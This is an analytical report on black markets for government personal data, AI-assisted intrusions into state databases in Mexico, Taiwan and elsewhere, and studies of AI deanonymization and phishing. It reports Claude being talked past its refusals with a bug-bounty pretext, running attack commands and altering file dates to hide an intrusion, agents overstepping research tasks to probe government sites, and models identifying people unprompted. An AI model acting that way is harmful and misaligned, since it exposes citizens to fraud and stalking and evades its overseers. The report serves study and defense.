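SpyCloud thought the dataset was most likely the work of a Chinese criminal who planned to sell it or run an SGK from it. It had recently been assembled from unrelated sources and was stored on the kind of hosting service that ignores complaints. The labels that SpyCloud could decode mostly pointed to companies such as Alipay, the ride-hailing firm DiDi and perhaps KFC. One part seems to cover Fujian province and may come from official archives, but nobody has traced it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well China's government protects its databases.

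SpyCloud's *What's Inside the Massive Chinese Data Leak* reached the same view of an earlier collection, found in 2025. It reportedly held more than 4 billion records, including government and vehicle registration data. Researchers copied less than half of it before it went offline. In some places the compiler had swapped people's genders and ID numbers. The criminals who merged these many leaks into one database had left it without a password, as the Shanghai police had done with theirs.

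### Probiv in Russia

Russians call the trade in look-ups *probiv*, from a word for punching through. The investigative reporter Andrey Zakharov, quoted in Mediazona's *State of Probiv* (2025), describes two levels. The public can use Telegram bots and forums. Corporate security departments, banks and private detectives buy from a more exclusive network, which relies partly on corrupt officials who sell direct access to confidential government systems.

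There is good evidence that some of the records are genuine. In 2020 the investigative groups Bellingcat and The Insider identified the agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. The groups relied heavily on data from a police system that tracks travel between cities, and the authorities then arrested at least one police officer for leaking from it. Mediazona reported in 2022 that a stalker had used the same system to follow a victim.

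Prices give a rough measure of how hard a record is to get. The independent Russian outlet Verstka collected them in 2025 from people who trade on the forums, and Meduza translated its report as *‘Too much is slipping through’*. The cheapest government record in the comparison cost about $17 in 2022.

| Record | Price in 2022 | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport details | 1,400 rubles ($17) | 9,500 rubles ($115), sometimes 23,000 ($280) |
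| Basic details of a phone's owner | 1,300–4,000 rubles ($15–50) | from 8,500 rubles ($100) |
| A month of call and message logs | up to 30,000 rubles ($365) | up to 150,000 rubles ($1,800) |
| FSB border-crossing records | 2,500 rubles ($30) | up to 33,000 rubles ($400) |
| Property ownership report | 2,000 rubles ($25) | 2,500 rubles ($30) |

The price of a property report rose by a quarter, not much more than general inflation. Prices for passport and border records rose much faster, and one seller explained that "hardly anyone is willing to take the risk for peanuts anymore". The figures come from people inside the trade, who may quote high prices to attract business, and several are the top of a range. But the pattern is what one would expect if police and security officers had become more afraid of prison.

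At the 2025 prices in the table, a buyer might pay up to 56,000 rubles ($680) for someone's passport details and border crossings. The money would probably go to two insiders, because the interior ministry and the FSB run separate systems. If the databases were linked so that a single login searched both, the buyer would need only one insider.

Brokers already combine records themselves. In August 2025 police closed a service that sold detailed dossiers to companies, debt collectors, detectives and fraudsters, according to *МВД закрыло крупнейшие базы «пробива». В России накрыли настоящую фабрику персональных данных* (Antipov, 2026). The service held more than 25 terabytes of data, including passport data, addresses, incomes and credit histories. Some subscriptions cost over a million rubles a month. Customers could search through a web page or connect their own software to send queries automatically,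 and some resold their access on Telegram.

### The crackdown

In December 2024 Russia added Article 272.1, which covers trade in illegally obtained personal data, to its criminal code. The basic offense carries up to four years in prison, and running a service for the trade carries up to five. The maximum is ten years for members of an organized group and for offenders whose actions have grave consequences.

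In February 2025, police raided the team behind Eye of God, the best-known look-up bot, which closed soon afterwards. According to Mediazona, Himera, a rival that uses leaked databases, moved its employees out of Russia and cut off the Russian security services, which had evidently been using it.

In July 2025 a Moscow court ordered the detention of seven people in a data trafficking case, two in custody and five under house arrest. Mediazona found that four of them had the same names as former employees of the interior ministry's Main Information and Analytical Centre, which manages the ministry's databases. Four matches make it likely that these were the same people. The centre had also been a customer in the legal data trade, contracting with a surveillance company for a system that finds citizens by passport, vehicle or social media account.

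Police and the FSB shut five more platforms in June 2026. Danil Filippov, a senior official in the interior ministry's investigative department, said that one of them, Solaris, held data on 112 million Russians, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта площадка по пробиву с продажей данных 112 миллионов россиян* (2026). That number is equal to about three-quarters of the country's population. Nobody outside the investigation has checked it, and it may include dead people and duplicates.

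In October 2026 a former Moscow police officer received 13 years in prison for selling databases, including records of border crossings with travelers' photographs, to Himera's founders. Lenta.ru's *В боте по «пробиву» россиян нашли след силовиков* (2026) is based on a report from the Telegram channel Mash. The prison term is longer than Article 272.1 allows, so the court probably convicted the officer of other crimes as well.

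The authorities were worried about more than fraud, and also raided news outlets that had published material from police files. A source close to the presidential administration told Verstka that the leaks were no longer useful to those in power, and asked why the public should think "the state's information systems are full of holes". Zakharov expects the business-level sellers with good connections to the security services to survive by claiming that they use only public data.

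### Whether the crackdown worked

At the end of 2025, President Putin said that fewer personal details were leaking and that losses from phone fraud had fallen by 33 percent. Sergei Boyarsky, who heads the information policy committee in Russia's lower house, said there were 13 times fewer leaks than in 2024.

*Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue* (Kolomychenko, 2026) compares these claims with other official figures. Russia's communications regulator counted 135 leaks in 2024, so a thirteenfold fall would leave about ten in 2025. But by October 2025 the digital development minister had reported 65, and the regulator more than 100. Private firms counted 592 leaks in 2024, and one private security firm identified 225 from big companies in 2025, so leaks may well have fallen, though the two private figures may not measure the same thing.

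Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, estimates that phone fraudsters stole 120 billion rubles in 2022, more than 250 billion in 2023 and at least 295 billion in 2024. One of its executives expected as much as 360 billion in 2025. That forecast contradicts Putin's claim of a 33 percent fall. The forecast is weaker evidence about probiv itself, because fraudsters can keep using old databases long after new look-ups become expensive.

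The claims continued in 2026. In September *Данные россиян больше не продаются* (2026), from the state-funded outlet Life.ru, announced that Russians' data was "no longer sold", but the story was about the closure of a single Telegram channel. In November the interior ministry said it had shut several of the largest services, but did not name them or say how many. The same month, victims of online stalking asked the head of Russia's Investigative Committee to look into services that find personal data, according to Life.ru's *Личные данные россиян оказались под прицелом* (2026). They evidently thought such services were still running. Antipov also pointed out that seizing a server doesn't remove copies that customers and middlemen have kept.

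Court records show that judges treated insiders lightly before the new law took hold. Verstka found that more than 94 percent of defendants in such cases received fines, community service or other sentences outside prison, but warned that the statistics also cover phone and online scammers, because prosecutors use the same articles against them. An interior ministry investigator who had looked up seven people as a favor was fined 150,000 rubles. A seller might later charge the same amount for one month of someone's call logs.

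The rise in prices is the best evidence that the crackdown had an effect, because the prices came from sellers who had no reason to flatter the government. It suggests that buying a new look-up from an official became harder, at least until mid-2025. Nobody has published comparable prices since the Solaris raid. The crackdown could do little about the records that buyers already had.

### Do buyers use AI?

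Nobody seems to have measured whether buyers on these markets use AI to search or combine government records, or train models on them. The methods are badly suited to finding out. People watching a channel see the offer and perhaps the price, and court files describe how a record left the agency, but buyers usually use the records on private computers. The closest evidence in the Chinese interviews came from one victim, who said that attackers had used AI to put his face into pornographic videos and posted them with his real identity. AI made the exposure crueler, but there is no sign that the attackers used it to find him.

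The documented uses of AI on this material are by people who study it. Marjanov and colleagues ran Google's AI model Gemma 3 on their own computers to sort messages by the type of data on offer. Agreement was 0.89 between two human coders and 0.77 among the coders and the model, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. SpyCloud advertises an AI agent that plans investigations and connects identities across more than a trillion pieces of data recovered from criminals. A criminal with a large enough collection could presumably build something similar, but the advertisement isn't evidence that anyone has. It also doesn't show how often the agent connects the wrong people.

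Buyers may not need AI for much of this work, because the records share identifiers that ordinary database software can match. In the January dataset, SpyCloud found 133 email addresses apparently belonging to China's foreign ministry, attached to 207 records. By following the phone and ID numbers in those records, it reached 563 records in total. AI would be more useful for linking records that have no identifier in common, a use researchers have tested in the laboratory.

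Training a model on the records would make even less sense for most buyers. A fraudster who wants someone's passport number needs the exact number, and a model might produce a plausible but wrong one. An SGK will return the original record for about a dollar. The market studies contain no evidence that criminals fine-tune models on leaked files to write more convincing scam call scripts, though some might.

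## Incident investigations: AI agents used against government databases

Since late 2025, attackers have used AI agents in several break-ins at government agencies, and the accounts are unusually detailed. In Mexico and Taiwan, investigators found the attackers' working files. In other cases, the company that ran the AI model could see the attackers' prompts. But most of the investigators sell security products or AI, and few outsiders have checked their work.

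### Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was looking for traces of hackers online when it found one attacker's files in public view. The files included long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit announced the discovery in February 2026, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A technical report followed in April.

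The attacker sent Claude 1,088 prompts (written requests), and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of the technical report. The attacker mostly used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. It generated about three-quarters of the commands run on the agencies' computers and helped write programs to exploit 20 publicly known software flaws. Another program sent technical information from 305 of the tax authority's servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports that the attacker used to decide where to go next.

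The attacker supplied the targets and a cover story, telling Claude the work was for a bug bounty, a reward that organizations pay for reports of security flaws. Claude objected when the attacker wanted logs deleted, replying that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude detailed instructions. About 40 minutes after its first refusal, Claude was running commands on a live government server, though it still refused some requests later in the campaign.

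Gambit's first count was at least ten organizations, one of them a financial institution, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*. The technical report settled on nine. SOCRadar lists records taken from seven:

| Organization | Records taken, by Gambit's count |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records |
| Mexico City civil registry | about 220 million civil records |
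| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter cards |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bid records |

The attacker also broke into the account system of Tamaulipas state and the email server of Mexico City's health department. At the tax authority, they built a service that pulled live data from several government sources and used it to forge tax certificates with real people's details. Curtis Simpson of Gambit said the attacker had asked Claude where else the government kept identities. Mexico did not keep these records in one place, so the attacker went from agency to agency.

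### How many Mexicans?

The 195 million taxpayer records cannot all describe different living residents, because Mexico had 132.3 million inhabitants in 2024, according to the Auditoría Superior de la Federación, the federal audit office. Gambit's Eyal Sela called them "identities", while SOCRadar calls them records. Neither explains the extra 60 million or so. The most likely explanation is that the tax register includes people who have died or left, as Denmark's population register does, and also holds companies and lists some people twice.

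The civil registry figure is stranger. Mexico City has about nine million residents, so 220 million records would be about 24 for each. A person usually has a birth record, perhaps a marriage record or two and eventually a death record. The total might include scanned pages, duplicates or records from the rest of the country. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Sela's report as giving the number of civil records as 295, presumably because someone left out the word "million".

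Gambit originally estimated that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen. If that covers everything in the table, the average record is only about 300 bytes, enough for a name, an identity number and an address but not for a scanned document. The totals are plausible as counts of short database rows, but they are poor estimates of how many people the theft affected.

### What the Mexican agencies and AI companies said

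The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorized access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied any breach of its systems and said the attack had affected only federal networks, which contradicts the tax authority and the electoral institute, both federal bodies. According to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, the national digital agency did not comment on the breach. The government had announced in December that it was investigating a possible incident in public databases, but heise online's *Claude* notes that nobody knows whether this was the same incident.

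These denials are weak evidence against the recovered files. The attacker had tried to get Claude to delete logs, and on at least one server Claude altered file dates to make the intrusion harder to see, so clean logs would be expected even after a successful attack. The electoral institute's denial is the most likely to be an honest mistake, since 13,800 voter cards would be easy to miss.

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This statement is the best outside support for those claims, because Anthropic could compare the files with its own records and had no reason to want the story to be true. It supports the claim that the attacker used Claude, but not the number of records stolen.

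OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said its tools had refused attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports written by GPT-4.1. Perhaps the model refused explicit requests for help with hacking and answered the others, because summarizing a server's settings looks like ordinary IT work.

### Taiwan, July 2026

In August 2026 the security company Dream published research on an attack against an unnamed Asian government. The *Financial Times* identified the government as Taiwan's and the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed where the attackers came from.

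Dream found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The attackers had built their system from two agent programs that anyone can download for free. It attacked in 12 waves over four days, with up to eight agents working at once, each on a different target or technique. When one approach failed, the agents switched to another without being told to.

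The agents started from one government portal and mapped 21 connected systems. They cracked 85 employee accounts and copied 2,564 personnel records, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the agents also moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

People must at least have chosen the target and set up the system. The campaign came in 12 waves, so someone may have reviewed the results and redirected the agents between them, although a timer could also have started each wave. The term "fully autonomous" may therefore fit the individual waves better than the whole campaign.

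Autonomy did not make the theft large. A single company login in the Danish case yielded over 3,000 times as many records because it could access data on nearly the whole population, which the Taiwanese accounts apparently could not. The spread to the nuclear agency and the energy companies is more worrying than the number of records, because a spy might want a few thousand officials' files for the same reason OPM's files were valuable.

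All the published figures seem to come from Dream. Tenable and the news sites repeated them, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Dream's chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, called the degree of autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government, but Dream sells defenses and has an interest in saying so. The archive is detailed enough that Dream is unlikely to have invented its account outright, but someone outside the company would need to examine it to confirm how little the attackers did by hand.

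### A North African technology authority, 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the only first-hand account of this theft. The September report covers operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. The attackers stole a login for the authority's remote-access system and used it to take over the central server that manages accounts. They then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

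Anthropic said its findings were consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved data out, while a person chose each target. Anthropic describes the stolen material as the authority's full credential database, so the 300,000 may be people with accounts on government services rather than part of a population register.

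In October the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, drew attention to the case. Whitehead (2026), in *ISS*, summarized its account for the news site iAfrica and gave the same figures, so it is probably Anthropic's account secondhand. The American trade publication CyberScoop also took its figures from Anthropic. Nobody has named the country, so outsiders can't ask the authority for its version.

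Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but much less of what they did elsewhere. The company also has mixed incentives, because the report embarrasses it by showing criminals and spies using Claude successfully, but also advertises its ability to catch them.

### What attackers do with AI after a theft

AI companies were reporting break-ins at government databases before the Mexican case. In August 2025 Anthropic reported misuse of its tools against telecom companies and government databases in Vietnam, according to GRC Outlook. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described Chinese state-backed hackers who manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with little supervision. They targeted about 30 organizations, including government agencies, and got into a small number, according to the Council on Foreign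 Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*.

According to the September 2026 report, the group behind the North African theft used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of data from its victims. The data included bulk exports of mailboxes, which would take a human team a long time to read.

A lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine called fafsearch and loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. The hacktivist added material from their own break-ins at political organizations and published the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

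Fafsearch is much like the Chinese SGKs and is the clearest known case of someone using AI to combine stolen state records into such a service. Claude's main contribution was writing the software. The finished engine standardized the format of identity and phone numbers and then matched them, which doesn't require a language model.

In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, including two computer science undergraduates, obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They ran groups of agents in parallel, and some agents kept working while the operators were away. Anthropic does not say how many citizens were in the files or what the operators did with the data.

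In Mexico, as far as the published accounts show, GPT-4.1 read technical information about the tax authority's servers, and neither model read through the 195 million tax records. Live Science describes ChatGPT as making sense of stolen documents, which could suggest otherwise. An attacker forging a certificate for one person can look up that person with an ordinary database query.

### What AI changed

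The clearest change in the files is speed. Claude revised one attack script eight times in seven minutes. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, found that the attacker's program for controlling hacked computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos examined more than 350 of the recovered files at Gambit's request and judged that AI had cut the development of such tools from days or weeks to hours. That estimate is an expert comparison with past cases, since nobody has observed the same attacker working without AI.

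AI also seems to have reduced the number of people needed. Gambit described a single operator, although Live Science wrote of a small group. The files fit one person fairly well, since 1,088 prompts over about seven weeks is roughly 22 a day, which one person could easily manage. Checking the raw technical data behind 2,597 server reports by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken one person about 16 working weeks. But several people can share a login, so the number of attackers is still a guess.

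The attacker also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial equipment. While exploring the Monterrey water utility's office network, Claude came across a server linked to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. It identified the server as a valuable target without being told to look for one.

Anthropic's investigators reached a similar view across their cases. They wrote that the attacks were "familiar", relying on stolen passwords, exposed services and outdated software, and that AI had made the labor cheaper. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

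### Were weak passwords and old software to blame?

A lot of evidence suggests that ordinary neglect may explain the thefts and that AI may have been incidental. The 20 attack programs in Mexico exploited flaws that were already public. Some of the systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and Michoacán stored about 2,000 users' passwords in readable form.

Another Mexican breach is also good evidence for this. In late January 2026, while the attacker in Gambit's report was still active, a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from federal, state and party institutions, including the tax authority. That is about 15 times the volume that Gambit first reported stolen. TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026) reported that the leak affected more than 36 million people. It blamed weak cybersecurity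 law, constant changes of government and low spending on technology, none of which involves AI.

The Monterrey utility comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same attacker used the same AI tools against it in the same weeks. SOCRadar reports that the utility's systems resisted further intrusion because staff had kept software up to date and managed passwords more carefully. Claude tried a long list of likely passwords on the server linked to the control systems, and none worked. Still, Dragos called the compromise of the office network significant, and the attacker stole little partly because a water utility has no national register to steal.

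Neglect probably determined which agencies the attacker could get into, but it doesn't explain how one person got through so many of them so quickly. Chronus also reached many institutions, but it is a group, while the attacker Gambit investigated seems to have worked alone with two commercial AI subscriptions. If that is right, AI will matter most for agencies with poor security that have been safe so far because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time. Anthropic similarly argues that when an attack costs less and the likely reward stays the same, marginal targets become worth attacking.

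This also weakens one argument for keeping records in separate stores, which is that a thief must break into each one. The Mexican attacker did that, and Claude did much of the extra work. Good security at each agency would still have helped, as it did in Monterrey.

### Which attackers investigators can see

These cases came to light in two main ways. Gambit and Dream found files that the attackers had failed to protect, and Anthropic saw activity on its own service. A spy agency that ran a downloaded model on its own computers and guarded its files would not appear in either kind of report. Anthropic told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that it had already seen some actors switch to open-source models after its safeguards got in their way. Claude may be prominent in these accounts partly because Anthropic publishes so much.

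The recovered files are better evidence than a company's summary alone. At least two companies, Gambit and Dragos, examined the record left by the Mexican case. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 report because it contained no technical details that others could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report did include technical indicators for several groups.

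Regulators have no security products to sell, so they could be a useful check on the findings of companies that do, such as Gambit and Dream. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*).

Attackers may also have stronger models in future than the ones used in these cases. Anthropic found that all of the intrusions in the September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its stronger Fable or Mythos models. Attackers will therefore probably be able to work through old government systems more quickly, unless the companies' safeguards improve faster than the models.

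Some agents now probe government sites without any known attacker directing them to steal. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) traces aggressive requests to federal and state sites by agents that were apparently trying to collect public data. The requests included crude, failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education database and Canada's national archives. The researchers found no case in which the agents obtained anything that was not already public. But an agency that sees such a request in its logs can't easily tell whether it came from someone trying to steal data or from an agent overstepping on a research task.

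## Experiments: AI that identifies people from combined records

The hacktivist behind fafsearch combined stolen records by matching phone and identity numbers, which ordinary software can do. Researchers have tested AI on a harder task, identifying people from records that contain no names or such numbers. They usually know the right answers in advance, so they can count the AI's mistakes, which is rarely possible after a real theft.

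### Why joined records reveal more

Any fact about a person reduces the number of people they could be. In information theory, this reduction is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Identifying one person among 6 million, about the population of Denmark, takes log₂ 6,000,000 ≈ 22.5 bits. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of the population supplies −log₂ *p* bits. The table assumes that people are spread evenly over 78 years of birth dates, two sexes and Denmark's 98 municipalities.

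| Fact | Share of people it fits | Bits | Candidates left out of 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 1 in 28,500 | 14.8 | 210 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 3 million |
| Municipality | 1 in 98 | 6.6 | 61,000 |
| All three | 1 in 5.6 million | 22.4 | about 1 |

Suppose a health file without names gives each patient's birth date and sex. About 105 people fit each record. A housing file on the same patients gives only their municipality, which leaves 61,000 candidates for each patient. Linking the two files narrows this to about one person per record, on average.

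There is a lot of variation around that average. If people fell into the combinations at random, only about a third would have one to themselves. Real populations are also uneven. More than a tenth of Danes live in Copenhagen, so living there supplies only about 3 bits, while living on a small island supplies far more. The digital rights group EFF gives American examples based on 2007 populations. Living in ZIP code 90210, which had 21,733 residents, supplies 18.2 of the 32.6 bits then needed to single out one person on Earth, while living in 40203, which had 452, supplies 23.8.

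Bits of identifying information add up only when the facts are independent. A home address already reveals the municipality, so an attacker who has the address learns nothing more from a record of the municipality.

### Linkage before AI

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data without patients' names. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, she matched Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code to a government voter list that included his name. Sweeney later estimated that the same three facts single out 87 percent of Americans.

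In 2006 AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one of them to a woman in Georgia. That year Netflix released film ratings from about 480,000 subscribers for a contest, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the rating histories to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Both identifications took skilled people, and the Netflix work also required a purpose-built algorithm.

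### Matching anonymous writing to people

Researchers score identification systems on precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of identifiable people whom it correctly identifies. A system that answers only when it is nearly certain will have high precision and low recall.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested large language models in three settings. In the first, AI agents searched the open web for the person behind an anonymous profile. The researchers took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, and removed the names and links. The agents identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

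The same agents also tried to identify the participants in interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The researchers ran the agents on the interviews of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and the agents named 11 of them. No answer key exists for these interviews, so the researchers checked the names by hand. They judged nine to be correct, which suggests that at least nine of the 125 participants can be identified. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) had earlier linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works.

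In the second setting, the attacker knows a person's real identity and wants to find their anonymous account. In the third, the attacker wants to link two anonymous accounts that belong to one person. For these, the researchers built a pipeline with four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model summarizes the identifying details in each person's posts, such as their job, interests and location.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
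3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, so the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99 percent precision, the pipeline found 45.1 percent of the matches. It found only 4.4 percent without its reasoning stage, and an adapted version of the old Netflix method found 0.1 percent.

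For the third setting, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to rejoin them. At 99 percent precision, the pipeline rejoined about a third of users when they split the histories by time, but only 2.8 percent when they split them by film community. In the film test, recall was higher for users who had mentioned more of the same films in both halves. At 90 percent precision, it was 3.1 percent for users with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more.

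These recall figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links their LinkedIn page to a forum account isn't trying to hide, and removing the link afterward doesn't remove the other personal details they shared.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best setups each identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Two of those used models with downloadable weights, which an attacker could run without an AI company watching. For six setups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. With the names of people, places and organizations replaced by blanks, at least one model still identified 85 percent of a sample of interviews that models had identified before.

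### Two film ratings

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents that received only plain-language instructions. The researchers drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data and gave the agent a few of one user's ratings, after shifting about half the ratings by one star and moving the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find that user among the 1,000.

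In the hardest version of the test, where the attacker had only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2 percent of the time. The older method scored 56.0 percent, or 60.2 percent with a looser rule for matching dates. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3 percent, with wide variation between runs, so the gain depended on the model. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97 percent. AI helped most when the attacker knew very little, and joining records makes such cases less common.

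The team also returned to the AOL logs and chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm. Because the team chose promising histories, ten out of 40 is a poor estimate of the risk to a typical AOL user.

Another of the team's tests is relevant to agencies that plan to give agents access to several data stores. The researchers made pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with a single person in both. They then asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases without being asked, and GPT-5 did so in 25 percent or fewer. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average rate to 7 percent. But a name left out of an answer could still end up in an agency's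 logs. When Wen and Li gave agents a similar instruction, the agents had already retrieved the name in 37 percent of the answers that withheld it.

### False matches in a whole population

Suppose someone holds a register of 6 million residents and wants to find the 1,000 who post on an anonymous support forum. Their system compares every resident with the posts, correctly flags 90 percent of the forum's members, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 members and about 60,000 non-members, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is about 1.5 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, it could wrongly flag only 100 people, or about one in 60,000.

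Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searched people who have a true match, and R is recall. W is the share of people with a match for whom the system gives a wrong answer, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it gives any answer at all. When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on F. In the forum example, π is 1 in 6,000, R is 0.9, W is zero and F is 0.01.

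The researchers used the formula to estimate that, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack could find 9 percent of the matchable people at 90 percent precision. That would require F to be about one in a million. The estimate may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because the test included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the attack made no errors on those 5,000 people, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700, and precision would then be under 2 percent.

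Larger pools of candidates also cause errors, because more people resemble the target. At 90 percent precision, the LinkedIn pipeline's recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. Extrapolating linearly on a logarithmic scale, the researchers projected recall of about 45 percent with a million candidates, but warned that such projections were coarse.

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) fitted 476 accuracy curves and found that straight-line forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong in either direction. In one example from its model, a technique that is right 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000 would be right only about 21 percent of the time among 10,000. The model also outperformed rules of thumb based on bits, so the table of bits above is better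 for seeing why joining records matters than for predicting how many people an attacker will identify.

How much false matches matter depends on who is searching. A fraudster who writes to the wrong person loses a few cents. If a secret police force or a violent ex-partner uses the same list of matches, the harm falls on the people wrongly flagged.

### What carries over to stolen state records

No published experiment seems to have tested AI on a leaked government register. Such a test would be hard to justify ethically, because the people in the register never agreed to it. The closest experiment is a Swiss study that used public state records as one of its sources.

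In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), Thees, Müller and Templ recruited 43 volunteers and simulated three weeks of phone location data around their real homes and workplaces. AI agents worked out each person's likely home address, checked the federal buildings register to see whether it was a single-family house, and searched directories and the web for a name. They named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. In 2007, a similar attack without AI agents named about 5 percent of 172 drivers.

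The researchers themselves could not identify 16 of the volunteers from public sources. An attacker with a stolen population register could probably identify most of them, because the register lists who lives at nearly every address. In an apartment block, the attacker would still have to work out which resident was the volunteer, perhaps by using tax records that name each person's employer. This is an inference, because the agents in the study used only public sources.

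Other results suggest that AI may be less able to identify people. Ko and colleagues searched 30 anonymized ChatGPT conversations that seemed likely to reveal something about their writers, and confirmed only one identity. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions, though those models were older than the ones in the 2026 experiments.

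AI would be most useful to a thief for free text in state files, such as therapy notes or police reports with the names removed. Using it to match records that share an identity number would waste money, since running the Swiss agents on all 6 million residents of Denmark at $2.24 each would cost about $13 million. If an agency has already linked its files by identity number, the thief gets the matches for free, and almost none are false.

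### Fraud messages for one person at a time

A criminal who knows whom a record describes can use its details in phishing messages, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested personalized phishing on 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Software searched the web for each email address, and AI models running on the researchers' own computers wrote a message based on the results. About 10 percent of recipients clicked, compared with around 4 percent for generic emails. Each personalized email cost about three cents.

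The gain from personalization was smaller than that comparison suggests. Most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and people without any clicked less often, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. Among people with little public information, 12.7 percent clicked on a personalized email and 7.6 percent on a generic one written by AI. Among those with the most, 6.3 percent clicked on a personalized email and 5.6 percent on a generic one. These comparisons are rough because the generic control groups had only about 100 people each. The researchers found that longer profiles led the models to paraphrase, which made the emails vaguer.

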